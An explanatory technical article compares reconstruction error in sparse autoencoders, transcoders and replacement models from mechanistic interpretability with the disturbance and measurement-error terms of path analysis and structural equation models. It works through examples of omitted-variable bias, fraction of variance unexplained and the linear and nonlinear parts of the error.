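# Unexplained residuals in mechanistic claims about AI models

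## What is left unexplained when part of a model is replaced by a readable approximation?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The networks are too large and tangled to read directly, so researchers often replace part of one with a simpler approximation, whose pieces they can label, and explain that instead. The approximation almost never matches the original exactly. The mismatch is a residual, which in statistics means the part of a quantity that an explanation does not account for. Social scientists have had residuals in their causal models for about a century and have argued for much of that time about what the residuals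 contain, and interpretability researchers now face much the same question.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation.

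The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer has several heads, which take information from the vector at one token and add it to the vector at another. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it takes from each token. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

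Both sorts of layer add their output to the vector that came in; they do not overwrite it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one round of this as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier tokens. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any point it is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

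The residual stream holds everything that the earlier layers have added, whether or not anyone can explain it, so despite its name it is not a residual in the statistical sense.

### Replacing activations and layers with sparse features

Networks are hard to read neuron by neuron because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one suspected reason, called superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. If so, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron. A feature is a direction or unit, within an approximation of the model, that is meant to stand for one readable concept.

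The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large public set of these tools, give the usual form:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

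Here $x$ is the activation and $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million of them. Training pushes down the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the number of active features. Without pressure towards sparsity, a network that wide could learn to copy its input, and nobody would be any the wiser. So the training objective itself gives up some accuracy in return for a short list of features. (In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team writes that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although it still trains and releases them.)

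The accuracy that the SAE gives up is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the activation minus its reconstruction. The "dark matter" of the title is the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with three entries, $x = (5, 10, 5)$, and suppose that two features are active. The first has direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and strength 5. The second has direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 10. With no bias term,

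$$\hat{x} = 5\,(1, 0, 0) + 10\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (5, 6, 8), \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x} = (0, 4, -3)$$

The squared length of the error is 16 + 9 = 25, and that of the activation is 25 + 100 + 25 = 150, so the error accounts for about 17% of the activation's squared length. Turning either feature up or down would not reduce the error, because the error is at right angles to both. A third feature with direction $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ would remove the error completely, but it would also have to be interpreted, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would stand for a concept anyone could name.

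A transcoder has nearly the same architecture but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. If $y = \text{MLP}(x)$, then

$$y = \hat{y} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

with $f$ computed from $x$ as before. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because SAE features are awkward to follow through an MLP layer. A feature before the layer may affect a feature after it by way of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the connection that a researcher measures on one input need not hold on the next. A transcoder stands in for the layer, so the direct link between two transcoder features comes down to a fixed weight multiplied by how active the earlier feature is. The meaning of the error changes along with the target. An SAE's error is a part of the model's state that the features miss, whereas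 a transcoder's error is a part of the layer's work that the features fail to reproduce.

A replacement model is the original network with some of its parts swapped for sparse approximations. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models from cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For an 18-layer research model, their largest version had 10 million features and left a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, a version with 30 million features left 21.7%. When they ran the full 18-layer replacement, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. This test is demanding because small errors compound from layer to layer and because the researchers had excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident.

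### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually report the size of the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. For a transcoder, the layer's output takes the place of $x$. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means one no better than guessing the mean every time. As the appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, the figure can also go above 1, when the reconstruction is worse than that guess.

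The mean in the denominator matters more than one might expect. In the example above, suppose the average activation over many tokens is $(0, 5, 5)$. The activation then differs from the average by $(5, 5, 0)$, whose squared length is 50, and the same error of 25 is now a half of the total and not a sixth. (A real FVU averages the top and the bottom over many tokens before dividing, so one token can only illustrate the point.)

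A single direction can dominate the score even after the mean is subtracted. In many language models, a few activation values are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it accurately, the FVU on everything else is roughly the reported FVU divided by $1 - w$, which in Qwen's case is about 890 times larger. A tiny FVU is therefore weak evidence that little is missing, unless one also knows how the variance is spread.

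FVU also means little without the number of active features, which researchers write as $L_0$ and average over tokens. In the worked example it is 2. Ameisen and colleagues report 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. Allowing more active features generally lowers the error but leaves more features to read.

To find out whether the error makes any difference to what the model does, researchers put the reconstruction back into the network in place of the original activation and let the later layers run. They can then compare the next-token probabilities before and after using the KL divergence:

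$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$, and $q(t)$ is the probability after the replacement. If the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the replaced model gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.14 (using natural logarithms). If nothing changes, it is 0. A related measure, often called delta loss, is the rise in the model's prediction error on real text after the same swap.

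FVU measures fit to the activations, and KL divergence measures fit to behaviour. Two SAEs can fit the activations about equally well but differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the model's loss by more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs did, although FVU was roughly comparable at all three places. This is probably because everything the earlier layers pass to the later ones goes through the residual stream SAE, while the output of a single attention or MLP layer is only one of the terms added together to form the residual stream.

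Neither number is enough to establish whether the replacement reaches its output through the same steps as the original. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

### Leftovers that the error does not count

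The unexplained part that researchers measure most often is reconstruction error, which circuit diagrams show as error nodes. Other things can go unexplained without increasing this error.

Some transcoders have a linear bypass, a dense matrix beside the sparse features that carries part of the input straight to the output. Paulo, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call this design a skip transcoder. The prediction becomes

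$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Whatever passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ is part of $\hat{y}$, so it counts as explained in the FVU, but no feature label covers it. McDougall and colleagues report that adding this bypass lowers FVU at a given number of active features. The lower score does not mean that a person can read more of the layer, because the matrix now produces some of the output that was previously part of the error.

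Researchers also hold parts of the model fixed while they study the rest. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their values on the prompt being studied, so that the direct effects of features on one another are linear and add up. Elhage and colleagues had shown that which token a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. An analysis with frozen patterns can account for the information taken, but not for why the head attends to that token.

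On some prompts, freezing attention leaves out the part of the computation that explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". It succeeds because some attention heads locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. With attention frozen, the analysis shows only that "Sally" came out because "Sally" was there earlier. The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The diagram traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

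No score reflects this loss. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original run and add the reconstruction errors back in, so the outputs match the original's exactly.

### Why a leftover bears on a mechanistic claim

A mechanistic claim states which parts of a model cause a behaviour, and how. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that saying a circuit computes a function, or that a feature controls a capability, is a claim about causal influence within the model. Ameisen and colleagues give a typical form: "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X".

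One of their cases is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Their diagram has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of sports in general. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and raises the probability of basketball while lowering that of football. To check this, they suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either group had a large effect on "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

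In the original model, the later layers receive the reconstruction error along with the features. Part of what makes the model predict "basketball" may pass through the error, and part may depend on attention patterns that the analysis took as given. How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that the Michael Jordan features raise the probability of "basketball" can hold even when much is left unexplained, because the intervention tests it directly. The claim that the model gets its answer by these two paths is much less secure, because a third path through the error would make it false without changing either path in the diagram.

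The stronger claim assumes what Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call feature completeness, meaning that the SAE captures every causally relevant feature. They audited a small, hand-picked sample of ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out assumptions of this kind. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction using refusal, where a model declines a request. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment supports the claim that changing that activation alters refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism.

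Claims that something is absent depend most on how complete the approximation is. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model ignores a user's nationality when it gives advice, and finds no feature for nationality among the active ones. If the normalised error is 21.7%, as in the Haiku replacement model, the researcher has left about a fifth of the measured quantity unexamined.

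## What does an error term stand for in a path model?

Path analysis, the ancestor of many causal models in the social sciences, began with the coats of guinea pigs. In 1920 the geneticist Sewall Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each determined an animal's pattern of white and coloured patches. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) describes his diagram, in which three arrows run into each guinea pig, one from heredity, one from the environment that litter mates share before birth, and one from what he called "the residue, largely irregularity in development".

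Each arrow had a number called its path coefficient. Wright defined this as how much the effect would vary if only that cause varied, divided by how much it varies in total. When the causes are independent, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Suppose heredity has a coefficient of 0.7 and environment has a coefficient of 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.5, so the residue has to account for the other half, with a coefficient of about 0.71.

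The residue in this calculation is found by subtraction, not measurement. Yet it has an arrow in the diagram, as heredity does, as though it were a cause. Social scientists have disagreed ever since about whether an error term is a cause or just the remainder of a calculation.

### Boxes, arrows and arcs

Bollen and Pearl (2012) set out the modern conventions for path diagrams in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*. Boxes hold measured variables, and ovals hold latent variables, which are in the theory but not in the data. A straight arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a cause can also work indirectly through a chain of arrows. Each outcome also has an arrow running into it from a symbol with no box around it, which is the error term. A curved arrow with a head at each end joins two variables that are associated for reasons the diagram doesn't specify.

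Wright also showed how to calculate the correlation between two variables from a diagram, by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products. If hot weather has a coefficient of 0.7 on ice cream sales and another of 0.7 on deaths in swimming pools, and nothing else connects sales and deaths, their correlation is 0.49.

The researcher has to supply the arrows. In 1922 Henry Niles accused Wright of confusing correlation with causation, and Wright answered that he had "never made the preposterous claim" that his coefficients gave a general way to deduce causes. His method combined the correlations with what the researcher already knew about the causes. Where the researcher lacked that knowledge, the method could still show what a hypothesis implied. Leaving out an arrow is therefore also an assumption, and Bollen and Pearl consider it a stronger one than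 drawing the arrow, because it fixes the effect at zero, while an arrow allows an effect of any other size.

### Disturbance and measurement error

In the 1960s and 1970s, Hubert Blalock, Otis Dudley Duncan, Karl Jöreskog and others developed Wright's method into structural equation models (SEMs). Social scientists can rarely measure the things they have theories about directly, and many SEMs also allow for this.

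Take a theory in which a person's social capital, $\xi$, affects their depression, $\eta$. The structural equation gives the causal relation between the two:

$$\eta = \alpha + \gamma\,\xi + \zeta$$

The researcher has only answers to questionnaires, $x$ and $y$, so the model also needs measurement equations to connect the answers to the latent variables:

$$x = \alpha_x + \lambda_x\,\xi + \delta_x, \qquad y = \alpha_y + \lambda_y\,\eta + \delta_y$$

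The $\alpha$ terms are constants, $\gamma$ is the effect of interest, and each $\lambda$ is the strength of the link between a latent variable and its indicator. The general version uses vectors and matrices instead of single numbers and lets outcomes affect one another.

The disturbance, $\zeta$, stands for every influence on depression that the equation leaves out, such as illness or a divorce. The measurement errors, $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$, stand for everything that affects the answers besides the things being measured. Someone who misreads a question, or doesn't like to admit to feeling sad, adds to $\delta_y$. A perfect questionnaire would remove $\delta_y$ without changing $\zeta$, and a complete theory of depression would do the reverse.

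Researchers usually assume that all these errors average zero, that the disturbance $\zeta$ is uncorrelated with $\xi$, and that the measurement errors are uncorrelated with the latent causes and with each other. The causal reading of $\gamma$ depends heavily on the assumption about $\zeta$, and how believable that assumption is depends on what one thinks $\zeta$ contains.

### Omitted causes, pure chance or a leftover

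David Kenny, a social psychologist, thought the answer was simple. He had been reading a book on causality by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which discussed the meaning of the error term at some length, and he wrote to Pearl about it. In the letter, Kenny (2000), in *Causality and the mystical error terms*, supposes that the true equation for an outcome is

$$y = Bx + Cz + Dq + \dots + r$$

where $r$ allows for some truly random component. A researcher who includes only $x$ then has an error term of

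$$e = Cz + Dq + \dots + r$$

The error term $e$ is the sum of the omitted variables plus a bit of chance, and to Kenny it did "not seem at all mysterious". The one difficulty he saw was that, to estimate $B$, researchers usually have to assume that $e$ and $x$ are uncorrelated.

In *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, Pearl (2011) describes the error in much the same way. In his example of a disease $x$ and a symptom $y$, the error is all the factors other than the disease that could affect the symptom, such as genes and economic conditions. These factors are real whether or not anyone can measure them, and the researcher still has to judge how they relate to the rest of the model.

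Pearl goes further than Kenny, who takes a "true equation" for granted, by using an experiment to define both the true equation and its error term. By Pearl's definition, given in Brulé's *Causal programming* (2018), the equation $y = \beta x + \zeta$ is structural if, in an ideal experiment that sets $x$ and any other variables to chosen values, $y$ equals $\beta x + \zeta$ and $\zeta$ does not depend on the values chosen. The error is then the value $y$ would have if someone set $x$ to zero.

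On a second reading, the error is pure chance. The statistician David Freedman, a severe critic of path models, illustrates this in *As Others See Us* (1987) with two boxes of tickets. For each person, nature draws a value of $x$ from one box and an error from the other, and computes $y$ from the two. Because the draws are separate, the error is independent of $x$. But researchers often say that the error is the effect of omitted variables. Freedman points out that they then have to assume that the omitted variables are independent of the included ones and that changing $x$ would not affect them, which may well be false.

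Whether real chance exists seems to matter much less. Brulé treats randomness as a statement of the analyst's ignorance, while Kenny allows for real randomness in $r$. Either way, $z$ and $q$ distort the estimate of $B$, while a truly random $r$ does not, because it is unrelated to $x$.

On the third reading, the error is only the difference between the predicted and actual values. Bollen and Pearl quote the statistician Paul Holland, who wrote that the only meaning he had ever found for such an equation was shorthand for the distribution of $y$ given $x$. Denis and Legerski reach a similar conclusion in their history of path analysis. They argue that without outside grounds for the causal assumptions, the method is more like multiple regression, and researchers should drop the causal language.

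Holland's reading is hard to fault within its limits, but it leaves unanswered the question most path analysts are asking. A regression equation can run in either direction, because one can predict a disease from a symptom just as well as a symptom from a disease. But bringing down a fever does not cure the infection, so a structural equation has to run from cause to effect. Bollen and Pearl suggest making this direction explicit by replacing the equals sign with :=, the assignment symbol from programming.

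The least-squares slope makes a regression residual uncorrelated with $x$. A structural disturbance, however, may be correlated with $x$, and the data on $x$ and $y$ alone can't show whether it is.

### A wrong coefficient with a clean residual

Suppose that the truth is $y = 2a + 3b$, with no chance in it at all. Both $a$ and $b$ have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A researcher who has measured $a$ but not $b$ regresses $y$ on $a$:

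$$\text{Var}(y) = 4 + 9 + 2(2)(3)(0.5) = 19, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, y)}{\text{Var}(a)} = 2 + 3(0.5) = 3.5$$

The regression explains $3.5^2 = 12.25$ of the variance of 19, or about 64%. The residual is $y - 3.5a = 3b - 1.5a$, and its covariance with $a$ is $3(0.5) - 1.5 = 0$.

Raising $a$ by one unit and leaving $b$ alone would raise $y$ by 2, but the regression gives 3.5. People whose $a$ is one unit higher also have a $b$ that is half a unit higher on average, so the coefficient on $a$ also includes the effect of that difference in $b$. The excess of 1.5, called omitted-variable bias, is the effect of $b$, which is 3, times the half unit. The researcher would have no warning of this bias, because a plot of the residual against $a$ shows no trend and a larger sample gives the same 3.5 with more confidence.

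The disturbance in this example is $3b$, which has a variance of 9 and a covariance with $a$ of 1.5. The residual has a variance of 6.75. For a person with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, $y$ is 5 and the disturbance is 3, but the residual is 1.5. The residual understates how much is missing because the regression coefficient on $a$ includes part of the effect of $b$.

Changing the correlation between $a$ and $b$ changes the result a good deal, although the effect of $a$ is 2 throughout:

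| Correlation of $a$ and $b$ | Regression slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 64% |
| 0 | 2 | 31% |
| −2/3 | 0 | 0% |

The regression gives the correct coefficient in the middle row, where it explains less than half as much variance as in the first. In the last row, $a$ appears to have no effect. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether a coefficient is right. That depends on whether the omitted cause is correlated with the included one.

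In Freedman's example, the logarithm of income rises by 0.05 for each year of schooling, and the errors look as they should in a textbook case. But family background affects both schooling and income, so 5% is a biased estimate of how much an extra year of school would raise people's incomes. The researcher can add family background to the model, and Freedman then asks about age, sex and ability. He doubted that social theory could reliably identify which variables belonged in the equation, whereas Gauss could get them from Newton's mechanics when he used least squares to find the lost asteroid Ceres.

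Even an error that is uncorrelated with $x$ can still depend on $x$. In another of Freedman's examples, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $y = x^2$. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. The error is $x^2 - 1/3$, which is uncorrelated with $x$ but completely determined by it. Anyone who trusted the line would conclude that $x$ has no effect on $y$, although $x$ is the only cause of $y$.

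### Correlated errors and the missing common cause

A researcher who suspects that something is missing from a path diagram can draw a double-headed arc between two error terms. Pearl explains that allowing two errors to correlate amounts to adding a latent variable that affects both outcomes. The arc doesn't identify that variable. Bollen and Pearl add that the association could have other sources, such as how people came to be in the sample.

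Adding an arc between error terms can make an effect impossible to estimate. In the worked example, an accurate diagram would have an arrow from $a$ to $y$ and an arc between their error terms. The data supply only one number, the covariance of 3.5, which is the sum of the effect of $a$ and the covariance between the errors. The true split is 2 and 1.5, but 3.5 and 0 would fit equally well, as would 0 and 3.5. Bollen and Pearl draw a diagram of four variables with every possible arrow and arc, which they describe as "near total ignorance" about where the data came from, and none of its coefficients can be estimated.

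Researchers therefore have to leave out some arcs to recover the coefficients, and each missing arc is a claim that two variables share no omitted cause. They don't always have to leave out every arc. According to Drton, Eichler and Richardson, in *Computing Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Recursive Linear Models with Correlated Errors*, the coefficients are almost always recoverable if the diagram has no loops and no pair of variables has both an arrow and an arc.

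One example is a medical trial in two phases. Researchers randomly assign each patient an amount of exercise, then measure their blood pressure. Next they assign each patient a diet, partly at random and partly based on exercise and blood pressure, and later measure triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Genes and life history probably affect both blood pressure and triglycerides, so the diagram has an arc between the error terms of those two variables.

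Suppose that neither exercise nor diet affects triglycerides. Suppose also that each unit of exercise lowers blood pressure by one unit, that each additional unit of blood pressure leads to one more unit of weight loss, that the blood pressure and diet errors have variance 1, and that the blood pressure and triglyceride errors have a covariance of 0.5. By Drton and colleagues' formula, a regression of triglycerides on exercise and diet gives exercise a coefficient of 0.25. Exercise appears to be harmful, even though the researchers assigned it at random. Among patients on the same diet, those who exercised more tend to have blood pressure that was high for other reasons, and those reasons also raise their triglycerides.

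### Measurement error in a control variable

Measuring an omitted cause and adding it to the model works only as well as the measurement does, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, with no direct link between the two. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a statistically significant correlation of 0.33 remained. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the actual heat, which is fairly typical for a single question in psychology. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

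Wright's rule shows roughly where the 0.33 comes from. With coefficients of 0.7 from heat to both sales and deaths, the correlation between sales and deaths is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Controlling for ratings with a reliability of 0.4 removes 40% of this, or 0.196, and leaves 0.294. Rescaling this as a partial correlation gives 0.37.

The part of the heat that the ratings miss goes into the disturbance of the equation for deaths, where it is correlated with ice cream sales. Measurement error and disturbance are separate in a structural equation model, but when a researcher treats a control variable as exact, any error in measuring it becomes an omitted cause of the outcome.

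Large samples make this worse because they make it easier to detect any association, including one that the control has failed to remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would find an effect that didn't exist. With 30 participants, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 12%. With 30,000 participants it was 76%, even though the correlations were only 0.2. Raising the reliability to 0.8, which psychologists generally consider acceptable, still left the rate at 25% in the larger sample.

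Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models (SEM), which can treat heat as a latent variable and the ratings as an imperfect indicator of it. In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, Andrew Gelman agreed with them about the problem but wrote that, in his experience, their solution often makes things worse. He suspected that researchers would have to give up some of their traditional goals. Three decades earlier, Freedman had objected that models with latent variables need further assumptions about how the repeated measurements relate to the thing measured, and that these are even harder to check. Yarkoni replied to Gelman that he was no fan of SEM either, or at least of what people commonly do with it. He still thought it was a big step forward for anyone who was going to draw causal conclusions from regression coefficients anyway, and expected it to show in many cases that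 a simple explanation was harder to reach than it had seemed.

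## Does reconstruction error behave like the error term of a path model?

A structural equation model has separate error terms for what a questionnaire fails to record and what a theory fails to explain. SAE errors correspond fairly well to the first and transcoder errors to the second, although interpretability papers rarely make the comparison.

An SAE's error resembles measurement error. The activation is like a person's depression, and the reconstruction is like their answer on a questionnaire, a readable record that is off by some amount. A transcoder's error resembles a disturbance, because a transcoder is in effect an equation for a layer's output.

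The social sciences' warning about omitted causes applies directly when a researcher uses the SAE features of one layer to explain a later layer. Whatever the SAE didn't capture becomes an omitted cause, like the part of the summer heat that people's ratings didn't capture.

The analogy is looser for the sources of the errors. Someone's rating of the heat may depend on thirst or mood, but an activation's reconstruction depends only on the activation. A disturbance stands for omitted causes such as a divorce, but an MLP layer's output depends only on the layer's input, all of which the transcoder receives. A transcoder's error is therefore closer to the error in Freedman's parabola example, where the equation included the only cause of $y$ but gave the relationship the wrong shape.

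### An error that researchers can compute and remove

Social scientists never observe the disturbance in a path model, only the residual from their fitted equation. Interpretability researchers can compute the reconstruction error exactly for every token, and they get the same error each time they run the same text.

Researchers can also delete the reconstruction error, put it back, or move it from one text to another, whereas someone using a path model to study people can't rerun a person's life without the divorce that contributed to the error term.

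The same freedom lets researchers test the rest of a network as well as the part they have explained. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between candidate circuits in a toy network, treats a circuit as one component and everything else as its environment, and swaps each between two runs. Several candidates scored perfectly when the circuit was swapped. Swapping the environment singled out one set of neurons, because it tests whether the supposedly irrelevant rest of the network can produce or destroy the behaviour. However, versions of the winning circuit with different connections between the same neurons all scored the same.

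### Why determinism breaks the independence tests

A causal diagram implies that certain variables are independent of each other. If $X$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $Z$, with no other connection, then $X$ gives no further information about $Z$ once $Y$ is known. Researchers can use a rule called d-separation to find all such independences from the arrows. They can then compare these with the data to test a diagram, or work backwards from the data to find one. The comparison works fully only if the diagram and the data contain exactly the same independences.

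Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that this generally fails when one variable is an exact function of others. Let $X$ be a list of numbers, $Y$ their mean, and $Z$ the mean plus some independent noise:

- Given the mean, the list says nothing more about $Z$, because $Z$ depends on the list only through the mean.
- Given the list, the mean says nothing more about $Z$, because anyone can work out the mean from the list.

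In any diagram where both of these independences hold by d-separation, $Z$ is also separated from the list and the mean taken together. But $Z$ depends on the two together, so no diagram has the right independences.

Disturbances normally prevent this problem. If $Y$ were the mean plus its own disturbance, the list would no longer determine $Y$, and $Y$ would still carry some information about $Z$ once the list was known. A network has no such disturbances. As *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* points out, each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, so no diagram over a network's activations can match all their independences.

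Reconstruction error doesn't provide the independent variation that an error term provides in a path model, because it is a function of the activation. If a researcher tests whether the error affects the model's answer while controlling for the activation, the result will always be that it adds nothing, even if half of the answer depends on it. This is because holding the activation fixed also fixes the error.

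Correlations still make sense, since activations and errors vary from token to token. But researchers can't determine from correlations which part of a network causes what, so they have to intervene. Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the diagram with a space that has one axis for each independent source of variation, and calling two variables independent if no axis affects both. They mention being interested in applying this to neural networks, but they don't develop the application.

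### Splitting the error into a linear and a nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2025) found that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so it is not pure noise.

Their main experiments used SAEs from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model whose activations have 3,584 entries. They ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and left out the first 200 tokens of every passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. That gave them about 247,000 activations. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 of these and scored it on the rest by $R^2$, the share of variance predicted.

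To split the error, they found the matrix $B$ and constant $c$ that best predict it from the activation:

$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{(Bx + c)}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon - Bx - c)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The nonlinear error is simply whatever the best linear prediction misses.

At layer 20, the linear prediction had an $R^2$ between 30% and 72%, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the error vector. Wider SAEs, and those with more active features, left errors that were harder to predict. (One might suspect that $B$ only corrects for reconstructions that are too short, since Gemma Scope's are about 10% shorter than the activations. In that case the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. It was around 0.5.)

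Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the "about half" figure averages the $R^2$ of the error's separate entries, which can have very different variances. If an error had two entries, one completely unpredictable with a variance of 99 and the other completely predictable with a variance of 1, the average would be 50%, but the prediction would cover only 1% of the total variance. They also give a wider range, from 15% to 72%, across the SAEs in the study.

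The size of the error is even easier to predict than its direction. At layer 20, a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted 86% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Except in the first few layers, the weighted sum was a much better predictor than the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's prediction loss.

Small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a large SAE's error well, though less well the further apart the two were in size. As the SAEs got wider, the linear error on a given token shrank and the nonlinear error stayed about the same.

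The averages follow the same pattern. For SAEs with about 60 active features, the fitted curve, as Shi and colleagues report it, is

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

where $N$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Halving the second term takes a dictionary about nine times as wide, and no dictionary removes the first. At a fixed number of active features, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error took up a nearly constant share of the activation's variance. In the SAE with 16,000 features that they studied most closely, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal. Together these findings give a rough breakdown:

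| Features in the dictionary | Total FVU | Nonlinear part | Linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The last row assumes that the curve still holds far beyond any SAE in the study. The nonlinear share was also less clearly constant at four other layers, two of them in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. There it fell somewhat as SAE width increased, although there were few SAEs to compare.

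Engels and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the nonlinear part. One was to replace the SAE's encoder, which picks features in a single pass, with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches step by step for a better combination of the same number of features from the same dictionary. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20: the attention output, the MLP output and the previous layer's residual stream. These predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this may be misleading.

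### Predictable from the activation, or correlated with the features?

In a path model, a disturbance that is correlated with an included cause leads to omitted-variable bias. Being able to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation does not imply the same bias for SAE features, because the activation contains that error.

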